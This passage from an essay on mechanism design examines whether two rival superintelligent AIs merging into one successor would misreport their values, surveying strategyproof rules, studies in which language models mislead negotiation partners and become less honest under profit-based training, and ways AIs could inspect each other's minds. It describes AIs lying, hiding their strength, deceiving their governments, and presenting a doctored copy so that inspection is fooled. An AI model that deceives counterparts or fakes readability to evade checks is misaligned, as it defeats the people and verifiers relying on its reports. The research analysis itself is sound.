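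Someone also has to set the ration. In the example, everybody knows that half the questions are important to each AI. But two rival AIs would have no past mergers to learn this from, and if each reported how many of its own questions were important, both would exaggerate. The contract could give both the same ration, which neither could enlarge by lying. However, an AI that cared strongly about 70 questions would then have to understate 20 of them, so some of the gains would be lost.

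### Bet on the resemblance between the AIs

Rationing relies on A's values revealing nothing about B's. If the AIs were trained on similar data by similar methods, their values may well be related. In 1988, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed how a seller could use such a relationship between bidders' values to take all the profit the bidders would otherwise make from their private information. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume independent values partly so that their result doesn't depend on this technique.

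The technique attaches a side bet to each report. Suppose each AI has either a strong or a mild preference for X, and the two have the same preference 80 percent of the time. When A reports, it also bets that B will report the same. It gains 1 if the reports match and loses 4 if they don't. An honest A breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If A lies, the reports match only 20 percent of the time, and A loses 3 on average. With large enough stakes, the expected loss outweighs anything A could gain by lying.

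The stakes grow quickly as the resemblance weakens. Under equal weights, B's false claim about X gained it 20 points on a scale where everything is worth 100. These are the bets that would cancel such a gain:

| How often the AIs' preferences match | Won if the reports match | Lost if they don't | Chance that an honest AI loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7 | 26.7 | 20% |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
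| 51% | 490 | 510 | 49% |

Any resemblance is enough in principle, but an AI can't pay 510 when everything in the negotiation is worth 100 to it, and honest AIs would often lose large sums through bad luck. A risk-averse AI would demand compensation for taking such a bet or refuse to sign.

The designer also has to set the odds correctly. If the designer thinks the preferences match 80 percent of the time and the true figure is 70 percent, an honest AI loses 0.5 on average for every 1 it stands to win. And honesty is best only if the other AI is honest. If B reports the opposite of its true preference, A does better on its bet by misreporting its own preference too.

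With only two parties, it's also unclear who should take the other side of the bet. If B pays A's winnings, B has a reason to report whatever makes A lose. A third party could hold the bets and would break even on average, but it would have to be rich enough to cover them and have no stake in the result. So a close resemblance between two AIs might help catch a lie in one report, but it seems a poor basis for the whole merger.

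### Destroy part of the gains

Money keeps people honest by making a greedy claim expensive. Without money, the parties can achieve something similar by throwing resources away. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, do this with a rule they call partial allocation:

1. Collect the reports and find the division that Nash's rule would choose.
2. For each party, work out what the other would have received in its absence, and what fraction of that it receives now.
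3. Let the party keep that fraction of its own share, and discard the rest.

In the running example, Nash's rule gives A 58.3 and B 50. Either AI would have 100 if the other were absent. A's presence lowers B to half of what it could have had, so A keeps half of its share. B's presence lowers A to 58.3 percent of what it could have had, so B keeps 58.3 percent of its share. Each AI ends up with about 29.2.

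A can't gain by lying, because its payoff is its true utility times B's reported utility, divided by 100. Nash's rule picks the division with the largest product of reported utilities, so if A reports honestly, the rule already maximizes A's payoff, whether or not B's report is true. B's claim of 69/31, which raised its payoff under the ordinary Nash rule, now shrinks the fraction B can keep and lowers its payoff from 29.2 to 28.7.

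This rule is strategyproof and requires no odds or money, but it gives both AIs far less than the 50 each could expect from drawing lots. Nearly half of X and more than 40 percent of Y go to waste.

Partial allocation does better when the AIs want different things. If A's ratio is 90/10 and B's is 10/90, each would get 90 under Nash's rule and keeps 81 under partial allocation. When both AIs have the same Nash payoff, partial allocation beats the lottery if that payoff is above about 71. Cole and colleagues prove that two equally weighted parties each keep at least half of their Nash payoff, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee both parties more than three quarters of theirs. Cheung's rule for many resources builds on partial allocation.

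Once the reports are in, both AIs would prefer that the successor use the discarded resources. If they expected it to, they would again have a reason to lie. The contract therefore has to bind the successor to leave the resources alone or give them to someone neither AI cares about.

Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák (2024), in *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees*, develop the idea of giving what the parties lose to someone else. Each party receives its full Nash share but pays a percentage of what that share turns out to be worth. In the X and Y example, A would pay half and B about 42 percent. Each would again keep 29.2, but all of X and Y would be in use and the fees would go to the collector. Dobzinski and colleagues also prove that if there are at least three outcomes and the parties could hold any positive values, percentage fees can support honest reports only for Nash's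 rule and weighted variants of it.

The collector has to be able to observe what each party gets out of the deal. A landowner who takes a share of the harvest can do this, and it might be possible with an AI whose utility is proportional to the energy it controls. But if the outcome's value exists only in the AI's own utility function, the collector has to rely on the AI's report, and the AI would report that the outcome was worth very little.

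### Accept some lying

Getting honest reports under these rules requires giving up so much that a designer might prefer a rule that lets the AIs lie but limits what they gain. The usual measure of that gain is the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which an AI can multiply its payoff by lying. A ratio of 1 means that the rule is strategyproof.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that Nash's rule has an incentive ratio of 2 for any number of parties dividing a budget among projects, which means that a party can at most double its payoff by lying. With two parties, this limit follows from Gómez's proof that an honest party gets at least half of its maximum. A and B can gain much less. The best division for B that leaves A with its guaranteed 50 is worth 57.1 to B, so lying can raise B's payoff by at most 14 percent.

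The equal-weights rule offers no such protection. Suppose A values X and Y at 99/1 and B values them at 98/2. If both are honest, A gets X and B gets Y, which is worth 2 to B. If B claims 100/0, it gets X, which is worth 98 to it, or 49 times as much. Aziz and colleagues find that several other rules are also easy to exploit. One of them raises the worst-off party as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Under that rule, the gain from lying can grow in proportion to the number of projects. In their simulations of Nash's rule, at least one party could gain by lying in almost every case, but never by much.

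They also prove that several broad classes of fair rules can't do better than a factor of 2, although the proofs use large groups of voters. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for two parties dividing a varied resource that has a ratio of 4/3 and leaves neither party preferring the other's share. The paper also constructs a range of rules between Nash's rule and partial allocation, so a designer can choose how much waste to accept in exchange for more honesty. One rule in the middle of that range limits the gain from lying to 41 percent and guarantees every party at least 61 percent of its Nash share.

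A lie can do a lot of harm even when the incentive ratio is small. Under equal weights, B's claim of 75/25 raised B's payoff by half but cut A's by more than half. The bound for Nash's rule also assumes that no party can report a deal as worse than no deal, which rules out Armstrong's extreme lie.

How much a party can gain by misreporting can also depend on whether the parties bring their own resources, as rival AIs probably would. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) cites earlier work showing that the ratio is at most 2 in markets where buyers with fixed budgets all report additive values. But when the parties trade goods they already own, it gives an example in which the ratio has no limit, largely because the market can settle in more than one way.

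Aziz et al. and Bei et al. both suggest that a small gain may not be worth the effort of studying the other parties and calculating the best lie. This argument is reasonable for people voting on a city budget but weak for two AIs that can calculate with little effort and are dividing most of the world's resources. The better argument for tolerating lies is that the result can be acceptable even when everybody lies. In the X and Y example, if the AIs settle on the same false ratio, each gets at least 50 and nothing is wasted.

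### Find the best deal that honesty allows

These options leave a designer with many rules that elicit honest reports, some better for A and some better for B. In *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979), the economist Roger Myerson asked which of these rules two parties with private information should agree on. Myerson replaced the ordinary set of available deals with the set of payoffs that incentive compatible rules can produce, which excludes deals that require a party to tell the truth against its own interest. Myerson then applied a version of Nash's product from Harsanyi and Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). This version treats each AI that B might turn out to be as a separate bargainer and gives the more likely ones more influence.

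In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) derives another solution from three conditions. The first is that rescaling the odds and utilities shouldn't change the solution if every decision stays the same. The second resembles Nash's condition that removing deals nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the solution. The third is that if no honest rule can improve on tossing a coin to decide which party dictates the terms, the coin toss counts as a fair solution.

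The resulting rules are fair and efficient in terms of what Myerson calls virtual utility, which is each party's real utility adjusted for the temptation to lie. The best voluntary rule for trading Z makes this kind of adjustment. It lowers A's value by a third of its distance from 1, raises B's value by a third, and has them trade whenever A's adjusted value is higher. If Z is worth 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B, the adjusted values are 0.47 and 0.4, so they trade. If Z is worth 0.4 to B, its adjusted value is 0.53, and they don't trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2. A is tempted to pose as an AI that has less use for Z, so the rule makes such AIs less likely to get it.

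Private information also affects how the AIs argue about the rule itself. An AI that is secretly strong would like a rule that favors strong AIs, but asking for one would reveal its strength. It has to support a rule that a weaker AI in its position could also have proposed. Each side's proposal therefore has to balance what it would want if it were strong against what it would want if it were weak, as well as compromise with its opponent.

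There is some reason to think real negotiations could reach these solutions. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study parties whose contracts depend on facts they are hiding now but that will be public or verifiable when the contract takes effect. As the obstacles to bargaining disappear, the efficient outcomes of their model fall within Myerson's 1984 solution. That would fit two AIs whose secrets about resources or weapons will come out when they hand everything over. The AIs still have to agree on the odds of each value the other might hold if some secrets stay hidden, or if they use any of Myerson's solutions.

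| Option | What the AIs give up | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|
| Charge each AI for its average harm to the other | The right to refuse once they know their own values | The odds of each possible value, and a currency that both sides value |
| Sign early | The chance to wait, and to back out after bad news | That neither AI has learned its secret yet |
| Ration claims | The freedom to claim that everything is important | How often each preference occurs, and that the values are independent |
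| Bet on resemblance | Protection from large losses through bad luck | Exactly how the AIs' values are related |
| Destroy part of the gains | Nearly half the value in the X and Y example | That half of a share is worth half as much, and that the waste will be permanent |
| Accept lying under Nash's rule | Honest reports, and some of the honest party's payoff | What each side would get without a deal, and that no deal is worse than that |

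## Estimate how readily AI systems misreport in negotiation

Most of the rules discussed so far are meant for AIs that lie whenever lying benefits them. Nobody can test that assumption on superintelligences yet, but researchers have watched current language models negotiate when they have something to hide.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) has the same model play both buyer and seller, haggling over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. For the rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price is a random figure between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest is between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides name a price and send a message. They trade at the midpoint of their prices as soon as the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, and get nothing if that never happens. Because the two ranges don't overlap, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem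 doesn't apply, and the two sides only have to settle how to split the gain.

The experiment has four versions: both sides know both limits, only the seller knows both, only the buyer knows both, or each side knows only its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each played 80 games of every version, or 320 games per model.

GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts alongside the true limits and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading statements that are technically true, and 2, the neutral point, means withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. Informed sides seldom lied outright, but they routinely misled their opponents or hid what they knew. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95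 as a fair price. Other cases were more blatant, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that stated a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

The informed side didn't profit from misleading the other side. Uninformed buyers got 58 to 70 percent of the gain and uninformed sellers got 62 to 68 percent, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. The uninformed side tended to start with an ambitious price, and the informed side conceded. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the other side's opening price didn't depend on any claim that could be doubted.

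Each model played only against itself, so whatever one copy won the other lost, and the average payoff had to come out near half the gain. The models' average payoffs were therefore almost identical, although their average honesty scores ranged from 1.11 to about 1.36. This similarity doesn't show that a negotiator loses nothing by being honest.

There are other reasons for caution. GPT-5.2 judged all the games, including its own. The models had no memory of earlier games, so they had no reputation to protect. They were also haggling over prices, where people commonly bluff, rather than stating what they value. Developers have since released much stronger models.

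### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The reward was the trained side's share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal.

Training the buyer moved the price in the buyer's favor by about 45 percent of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller moved the price in the seller's favor by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. When a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14 percent of the available gain.

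Nothing in the reward encouraged deception. In one example from the self-play training, the messages stayed as bland as before and only the prices became more extreme, so someone checking the chat for lies would have noticed little. The training results come from one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but the same thing happened years earlier with much cruder systems.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner whose values they couldn't see. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, who were generally honest. The researchers then trained them to maximize their own score and let them simulate how a conversation might continue before choosing what to say. Some began to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could concede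 them later, as B did with resource Z. In one conversation, a network that valued only the two hats asked for the books and hats, then offered to give up the books if it could keep the hats. It scored 10 out of 10, and its human partner scored 6.

Hard bargaining led to fewer deals. People reached a deal with the imitating network 77 percent of the time but with the most aggressive one only 57 percent, even though walking away earned them nothing.

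Training now produces much stronger negotiators. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model that learned to win more than twice as much of the gain as leading models, including GPT-5.4. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a seller trained on its profits learned to probe buyers and to anchor the price with its early offers. Anchoring seems to be what worked for the uninformed side in the rice game, though it isn't lying.

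### More issues and better rules

A merger would cover many issues, and models seem to lie less when they have more than one thing to trade. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated against one another over a price, a job offer with several terms, and a license. A language model identified the lies, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 50.4 percent when only a price was at stake and 23.3 percent when there were several issues. For o4-mini-high, the rates were 46.8 and 6.4 percent.

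Zhu and colleagues suggest that price negotiations encourage lying because they depend on claims nobody can check, such as costs and rival quotes. A merger would involve many issues, but its central claims, about what each AI values, would be just as hard to check, so the lower rates are less reassuring there.

*PieArena* offers better evidence on whether lying helps a model negotiate, because different models played each other. The more a model lied relative to its opponent, the larger its share of the gain tended to be. A one-standard-deviation increase in that difference was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points. This association is small, and lying may not be the cause, since a model that bargains hard might both lie more and win more. Grok 4 stayed competitive with a lie rate of about 11 percent, compared with about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

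Models also respond to the rule they face. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted their true rankings when acting as applicants, such as students ranking high schools. The instructions explained how each rule assigned places but not whether honesty was the best policy.

Under random serial dictatorship, where applicants choose in random order, nearly all the models' rankings were honest. This rule is strategyproof and closely related to random dictatorship, but people told the truth only 40 to 60 percent of the time in earlier experiments with it. The models often misreported under the Boston rule, which gives out places to first choices before it considers anyone's second choice. An applicant who aims too high can then lose its second choice as well, so it may do better by ranking a safer school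 first. But even under another strategyproof rule, where honesty was safe, Gemini was typically honest only 70 to 90 percent of the time.

These results favor using a strategyproof rule despite its drawbacks, at least with AIs that understand it. A record of honesty in earlier deals is weaker protection. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) set up repeated negotiations among five parties, one of which had secret instructions to prevent any agreement. The parties rated one another after each game, which let the other four identify the saboteur within a few games. The ratings raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the models also had guidance on how to use them. But a merger happens only once, so an AI that plans to lie in it has every reason to be honest in the smaller deals that come first.

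### Merging people's preferences

The nearest thing to a merged utility function today is a reward model trained on several people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an AI's answers, a reward model learns to score answers the way they would, and developers train the AI to earn high scores. If the people disagree, the reward model has to combine their values, and each person may gain by misreporting their own.

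*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the standard method in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative ranked below it. This gives contributors a reason to misreport, because a contributor can help its favorite by ranking the strongest competitor last.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two contributors report their values and a method adds them up. The first contributor cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. One answer scores 1/2 on both qualities, and another scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both contributors are honest, the first answer wins by 1 to 3/4, and the first contributor gets 1/2. If that contributor claims to dislike warmth as much as it likes brevity, the first answer's total drops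 to 1/2 and the second answer wins. The first contributor then gets 3/4 and the second gets nothing. This resembles Armstrong's extreme lie, because the liar pretends to be harmed by what the other party wants.

A single liar can also outweigh any number of honest contributors. Suppose everyone else mildly favors one answer, and the liar would gain very slightly from another, which also has a great deal of some quality that nobody cares about. If the liar claims to care about that quality as strongly as the format allows, the second answer wins, and the group loses almost all the value it could have had.

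Making the method strategyproof can greatly reduce the total value it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k contributors, any strategyproof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. As with random dictatorship, the loss is greatest when each contributor has a different favorite but values the same compromise almost as much. Part of the proof assumes at least four contributors, but two AIs using random dictatorship could also lose about half of the best possible total value.

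The proposed method estimates how much weight each contributor puts on each quality and takes the median instead of the average. A contributor whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable plausible weights. These errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each contributor makes more comparisons. The method assumes that the AI can adjust each quality independently, and it approaches the best possible result only as the number of contributors grows.

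Taking the median doesn't help two AIs, because the median of two numbers is normally their average. For X and Y, taking the median is the same as using the equal-weights rule, which B exploited by claiming 75/25.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that counts only which option each contributor prefers in each decision, not how strongly. Exaggerating under this rule achieves nothing, but two AIs would tie on every question they disagree about. More usefully for a merger, the paper also shows that if each party's utility is a weighted sum of known features, a single model can have the same average effect as random dictatorship, where one party is drawn by lot to decide everything. Two AIs could therefore build one successor that serves each of them part of the time. Each would expect to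 do no better than under the draw, but would not risk ending up with nothing.

### What carries over to superintelligences

A superintelligence probably won't be as incompetent as the models were. Informed models in the rice game gave up their advantage, whereas a superintelligence would have little trouble finding a lie as precise as B's claim of 69/31.

It is harder to say how often superintelligences would lie. Some of the bluffing may copy the way people haggle, and an AI filling in a formal contract might behave differently. But a model that is honest when a few cents are at stake might not be when the prize is most of the world's resources. The effect of training seems more likely to last. Rewarding models for bargaining results made them less honest, though nobody tried to teach them to deceive. Developers in a race may well train their AIs to win negotiations.

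An AI might still value honesty for its own sake. How much it would lose by reporting honestly depends mostly on the rule. It would lose nothing under a strategyproof rule. In the X and Y example, an honest A can end up with 30 under equal weights, compared with 50 if both exaggerate. Under Nash's rule, an honest A can end up with 1.4 if B can use Armstrong's extreme lie.

If reports under Nash's rule have to be additive, an honest A loses because B can predict A's report and choose the best lie against it. If B were unsure what A would report and claimed 64/36 instead of 69/31, A would get 54.7 instead of 50.7 while still reporting honestly.

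An AI can gain by misreporting when it knows the other will be honest. Suppose the AIs trade Z at the midpoint of their two figures, with the same odds as before, but the contract requires each to report Z's true value to it rather than a price. If A knows that B will answer truthfully, A does best to report two thirds of its own value.

| Who tells the truth | A's average gain | B's average gain | Share of possible gain |
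|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
| Only B | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Both | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |

B's honesty makes the trade more efficient, but A takes all of the improvement and nearly half of what B would otherwise have gained.

A small change to the contract, requiring offers instead of values, would remove much of this handicap. An asking price isn't a statement about what something is worth, so an honest seller can ask $1.95 for rice it would sell for $1.29, as long as it doesn't misdescribe its costs. An honest B could then shade its price as freely as A. This works less well for a whole merger, because the successor needs a utility function to pursue and an honest AI can't supply a false one.

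Two honest AIs would do better than two liars if each knew that the other was honest, because they could make every worthwhile trade and avoid wars caused by hidden strength. But a liar would also claim to be honest. The AIs in *AI 2027* would find that claim especially hard to support because they let their governments believe that Consensus-1 would serve both countries. An honest AI that can't prove its honesty is at a disadvantage, because its rival will discount its true reports as if they were exaggerated. It therefore has a strong reason to let the rival look inside it, provided that the rival can't exploit what it finds.

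## Replace statements with inspection of the other mind

B could profit from claiming 69/31 only because A could not check the claim. If A could read B's ratio from B's code, network or past choices, the contract could use that ratio instead of the one B reports. The theorems about strategyproof rules would then not apply.

Inspection would also let the designer choose a rule without considering how well it withstands lies. If nobody relies on reports, the designer could, for example, pick the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule just because its division, 53.8 for each AI, seems fair.

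Some AIs will refuse inspection, and others may be impossible to read. The other side could refuse to merge with them, or it could offer them only a deal they can't exploit by lying, such as drawing lots. Offering such a deal might prevent some wars, but if it is too generous, AIs have no reason to accept inspection. For example, B expects 50 from drawing lots and 50.8 from Cheung's rule. If A reads B's values and applies Nash's rule, B gets 50, so it has no reason to allow inspection. B would have a reason under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because it would get 53.8.

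### Reading values out of a network

Two AIs might not have to turn their values into formulas. Each could isolate the part of its network that scores outcomes, and the successor could maximize a weighted average of the two sets of scores. Setting the weights would still require looking inside those parts, because the scores come in arbitrary units. Nash's rule ignores units, but applying it still requires knowing how each part scores every deal on offer. An inspector who only feeds in outcomes and records the scores could easily miss one untested outcome that an AI values a thousand times as much as all the others.

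An AI's values may also be too mixed with the rest of its thinking to isolate. Over a long period with many AIs, competition might favor AIs with separable values, because they could merge and share the gains. But two rivals negotiating in the middle of a race have to work with the architectures they already have.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe neural networks as incomprehensible to other agents, because their behavior depends on millions of numbers with no obvious structure, and different sets of numbers can produce the same behavior. Their agents instead act through ordinary source code, which a language model reads and responds to. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents forage together. The language model's reading is only approximate, since no method can work out what every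 possible program will do.

Source code would suit the successor, because both AIs need to check what they are building. It is less useful for finding out what each AI wants, because A could write a clear program for values it doesn't have, and B would learn nothing about A's own values from reading it.

### Why silence gives a party away

Even an AI with something to hide may have to let its rival inspect its mind. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called unraveling, in 1981.

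Suppose B's chance of winning a war against A is 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and A considers these equally likely. B can prove its strength without using any resources, or it can stay silent, but it can't fake a proof. A offers B a share of the prize equal to B's chance of winning, or to A's best estimate of that chance if B stays silent.

If every B stayed silent, A would offer 50 percent. The strongest B proves its strength to get 80 instead. A then knows that a silent B has a chance of 20, 40 or 60 percent, and lowers its offer to 40. A proof now gains 20 points, up from 10, for a B with a 60 percent chance, so that B also proves its strength. A silent B must then have a chance of 20 or 40 percent, so the offer falls to 30, and a B with a 40 percent chance proves its strength too. Only the weakest B has nothing to gain from a proof, so A treats any silent B as the weakest and offers 20.

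The same pressure applies to values. Under Nash's rule, B did best by claiming an X/Y ratio of 69/31, which made it seem almost as keen on X as A is. If B refuses inspection, A can assume that B values X and Y equally, and Nash's rule then gives B all of Y and none of X. B gets 40 from that outcome, but would get 50 by revealing its true ratio of 60/40. B therefore allows inspection, although it would much prefer to keep claiming 69/31.

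The argument works only if A interprets silence in a way that is bad for everyone who might be silent, and acts on that interpretation. Proof must also be available and take little from the payoff of the party providing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite earlier work in which unraveling stops because disclosure lowers the discloser's payoff or because nobody can be sure that a party is able to disclose. In the war example, if providing proof reduces B's payoff by 15, a B with a 40 percent chance would be left with 25. It does better by staying silent alongside the weakest B, since A then offers both of them 30.

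Doubt about whether a party can prove anything has a similar effect. Suppose half of all Bs, whatever their strength, have networks that nobody can read. A can then no longer treat silence as an admission of weakness. A B that can prove a 60 or 80 percent chance of winning still does so, but a B with a 40 percent chance stays silent and passes as unreadable, and A offers every silent B about 43. The strongest unreadable B also gets 43, a little over half of what it could expect to win by fighting, before subtracting the costs of war. An AI today can believably claim that its network is too complicated to read, which is one reason not to expect unraveling alone to reveal every party's strength.

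### When the reader would use what it learns

In the cases above, B loses at most a fee by providing proof. It can lose much more if A uses the information against it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of the hidden weak point, the neighbor holds off only because it would lose more from a wrong guess about the location than it would gain from a right one. An inspection would reveal the location, so the neighbor would no longer have to guess.

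An AI can also lose out when the other side can read its values. Suppose everyone knows that Z is worth 1 to A, while its value to B could be any number from 0 to 1. A makes B a single offer for Z, which B can accept or refuse. Without more information, A's best offer is 0.5, and B profits whenever Z is worth less than that to it. If A can read B's exact value, it offers that amount, so they always trade but B gains nothing.

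B would do better to reveal less. Suppose B can prove that it values Z at more than 0.5 without revealing how much more. If B gives that proof, A raises its offer to 0.75. If B gives no proof, A infers that the value is below 0.5 and still does best to offer 0.5.

| What A learns about Z's value to B | A's average gain | B's average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.125 | 75% |
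| Whether it is above 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 94% |
| The exact value | 0.500 | 0 | 100% |

Both AIs prefer the middle row to the first, but they might not end up there. If A assumes that any B that doesn't reveal its exact value has no use for Z, and offers it nothing, B can't gain by withholding that value.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes the general case in which a reader with full knowledge would leave the other party with just enough to accept. It finds that disclosure can lead to almost any payoffs that a neutral designer could produce by controlling what the reader learns. In some of these equilibria, the party with the secret does worse than if it could prove nothing. The third row is such a case, since B would have gained 0.125 on average if nobody could read it. An AI might therefore have good reason to stay hard to read even if it doesn't intend to lie.

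One-sided inspection is even riskier when the other side can still report its own values. B's best lies under Nash's rule, including Armstrong's extreme lie, all depend on knowing A's values. Hiding its values is one of the few defenses an honest AI has against a liar, and it loses that defense if it lets itself be inspected first.

### Opening up only to a partner that is already bound

DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional devices are meant to solve this problem of who goes first. Each side submits a device after learning its own secrets. In the simplest version, a device cooperates only if the other device is identical to it. A side that submits a different device learns nothing and is punished, so neither side has a reason to submit one.

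Under their theorem, such devices can support a deal in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and leaves each party at least as well off as the punishment would. A party's punishment payoff is what it could expect against its opponent when it knows its own secrets but not the opponent's. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for devices that can't disclose secrets, also required that nobody could gain by lying about their secrets, a condition that disclosure removes.

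In Bester and Wärneryd's model, no rule based on reports can guarantee peace when war destroys 20 percent of the prize. Suppose instead that both AIs use conditional devices, the punishment is war, and the deal is the split they would choose if they could see each other's strength. A strong side expects 62 percent of the prize from this deal and 52 percent from war. A weak side expects 38 percent from the deal and 28 percent from war. Both sign, and would do so however little war destroyed.

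This result requires much more than disclosures that can't be faked. Both sides have to start with the same probabilities for what each might be hiding. They have to be able to bind themselves to the punishment as well as the deal, even if carrying it out would hurt them. If the deal involves a lottery, they need a source of random numbers that neither controls. They also have to choose the same deal from the many that satisfy the theorem. An AI that wants an equal split and one that wants Nash's solution could submit devices that punish each other, even though both would have accepted either deal.

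Requiring identical devices is also fragile, because two AIs could write devices that do the same thing in slightly different code and go to war over the difference. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that checks what the other program does. It reveals its private information and keeps to the deal if the other program would do the same when facing it.

A's program checks this by simulating B's program, which in turn simulates A's program. This chain would never end, so each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes both do so at the same point. The programs aren't told how deep in the chain they are, because a program with that information could cooperate when simulated and cheat when acting for real.

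This version isn't perfectly secure, because a cheater will sometimes meet a program that cooperates without checking. If programs do this 1 percent of the time, a party can expect to gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff by cheating. That is small compared with the possible gains from cheating under the rules based on reports, but 2 percent of most of the world's resources is still a lot.

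The harder problem is letting another AI read a program without revealing the secrets stored alongside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an AI's strategy separate from the code for its private information. Alternatively, both AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other in full but can't act outside the box, and they report only what the two AIs agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

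In a merger, the box might not have to release either side's values, because the copies could work out the merged utility function inside it and send out only the finished successor. A could still infer something about B's ratio from how the successor divides X and Y, but only after the merger was complete. The country with the hidden weak point could also use a box, since the inspectors' copies could report on the army and forget the rest.

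Both AIs would have to trust the box and presumably build it together. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealized standard that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems can meet. They also doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. Two secretive projects racing each other are unlikely to have done so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's "value handshake" would need much of this transparency whenever the AIs' values are private.

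### Looking readable without being readable

An AI that plans to break its word gains even more from seeming easy to inspect than an AI that plans to keep its word gains from being easy to inspect. This may be the most serious objection to inspection, and it applies even when a careful inspector finds nothing wrong.

Suppose A promises B half of everything. B studies A's mind, understands most of it, and concludes that there is a 50 percent chance that A will keep the promise. If B prefers an average of a quarter of everything to a war, it signs. But B would have signed with any AI that looked the same to it, trustworthy or not, so A can break the promise and get everything instead of half. B's estimate of 50 percent was therefore too high, because an AI that understood how B decides would have no reason to be trustworthy.

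Inspection gives A a reason to keep its promise only if B's decision depends on whether A really will. B has to be able to tell a mind that will keep the promise from one that won't, and a general impression that most of the mind looks fine isn't enough. B also has to check that the promise binds all of A, including parts that might later overrule the rest, and that A means the same thing by the promise as B does. If A's concept of what it promised differs slightly from B's, A could sincerely deliver something that B considers worthless.

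Inspection is most trustworthy between AIs of about the same ability, because a mind can contain parts that a stronger reader can follow but a weaker one can't. An AI could be built to deal fairly with anyone able to understand those parts and to cheat everyone else. It would then keep its reputation with its equals while exploiting a rival that had fallen behind. If one AI is far ahead, it can read the other without being readable itself, so the weaker AI gets the least protection even though it needs it most.

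Rival AIs still have reason to bargain even if they can verify each other's goals. However well B understands A, it can't simply replace A with something it likes better, because A has its own power and can refuse. Some people conclude that bargaining over minds is pointless, because anyone who can verify an AI's goals that well could build an AI with the right goals instead. That argument is reasonable when people are deciding whether to release a dangerous AI that they still control.

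DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an AI has to prove that the code it shows is the code that governs its behavior. A could hand over a copy with convenient values while the original keeps running with different ones. B could compare the copy's choices with A's record, and large differences would reveal the substitution. A small shift in a ratio probably wouldn't show up, especially if the record contains few decisions like the ones the successor will make. A might also have altered the original's values before the inspection, which calls for separate checks.

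### How well people can read models now

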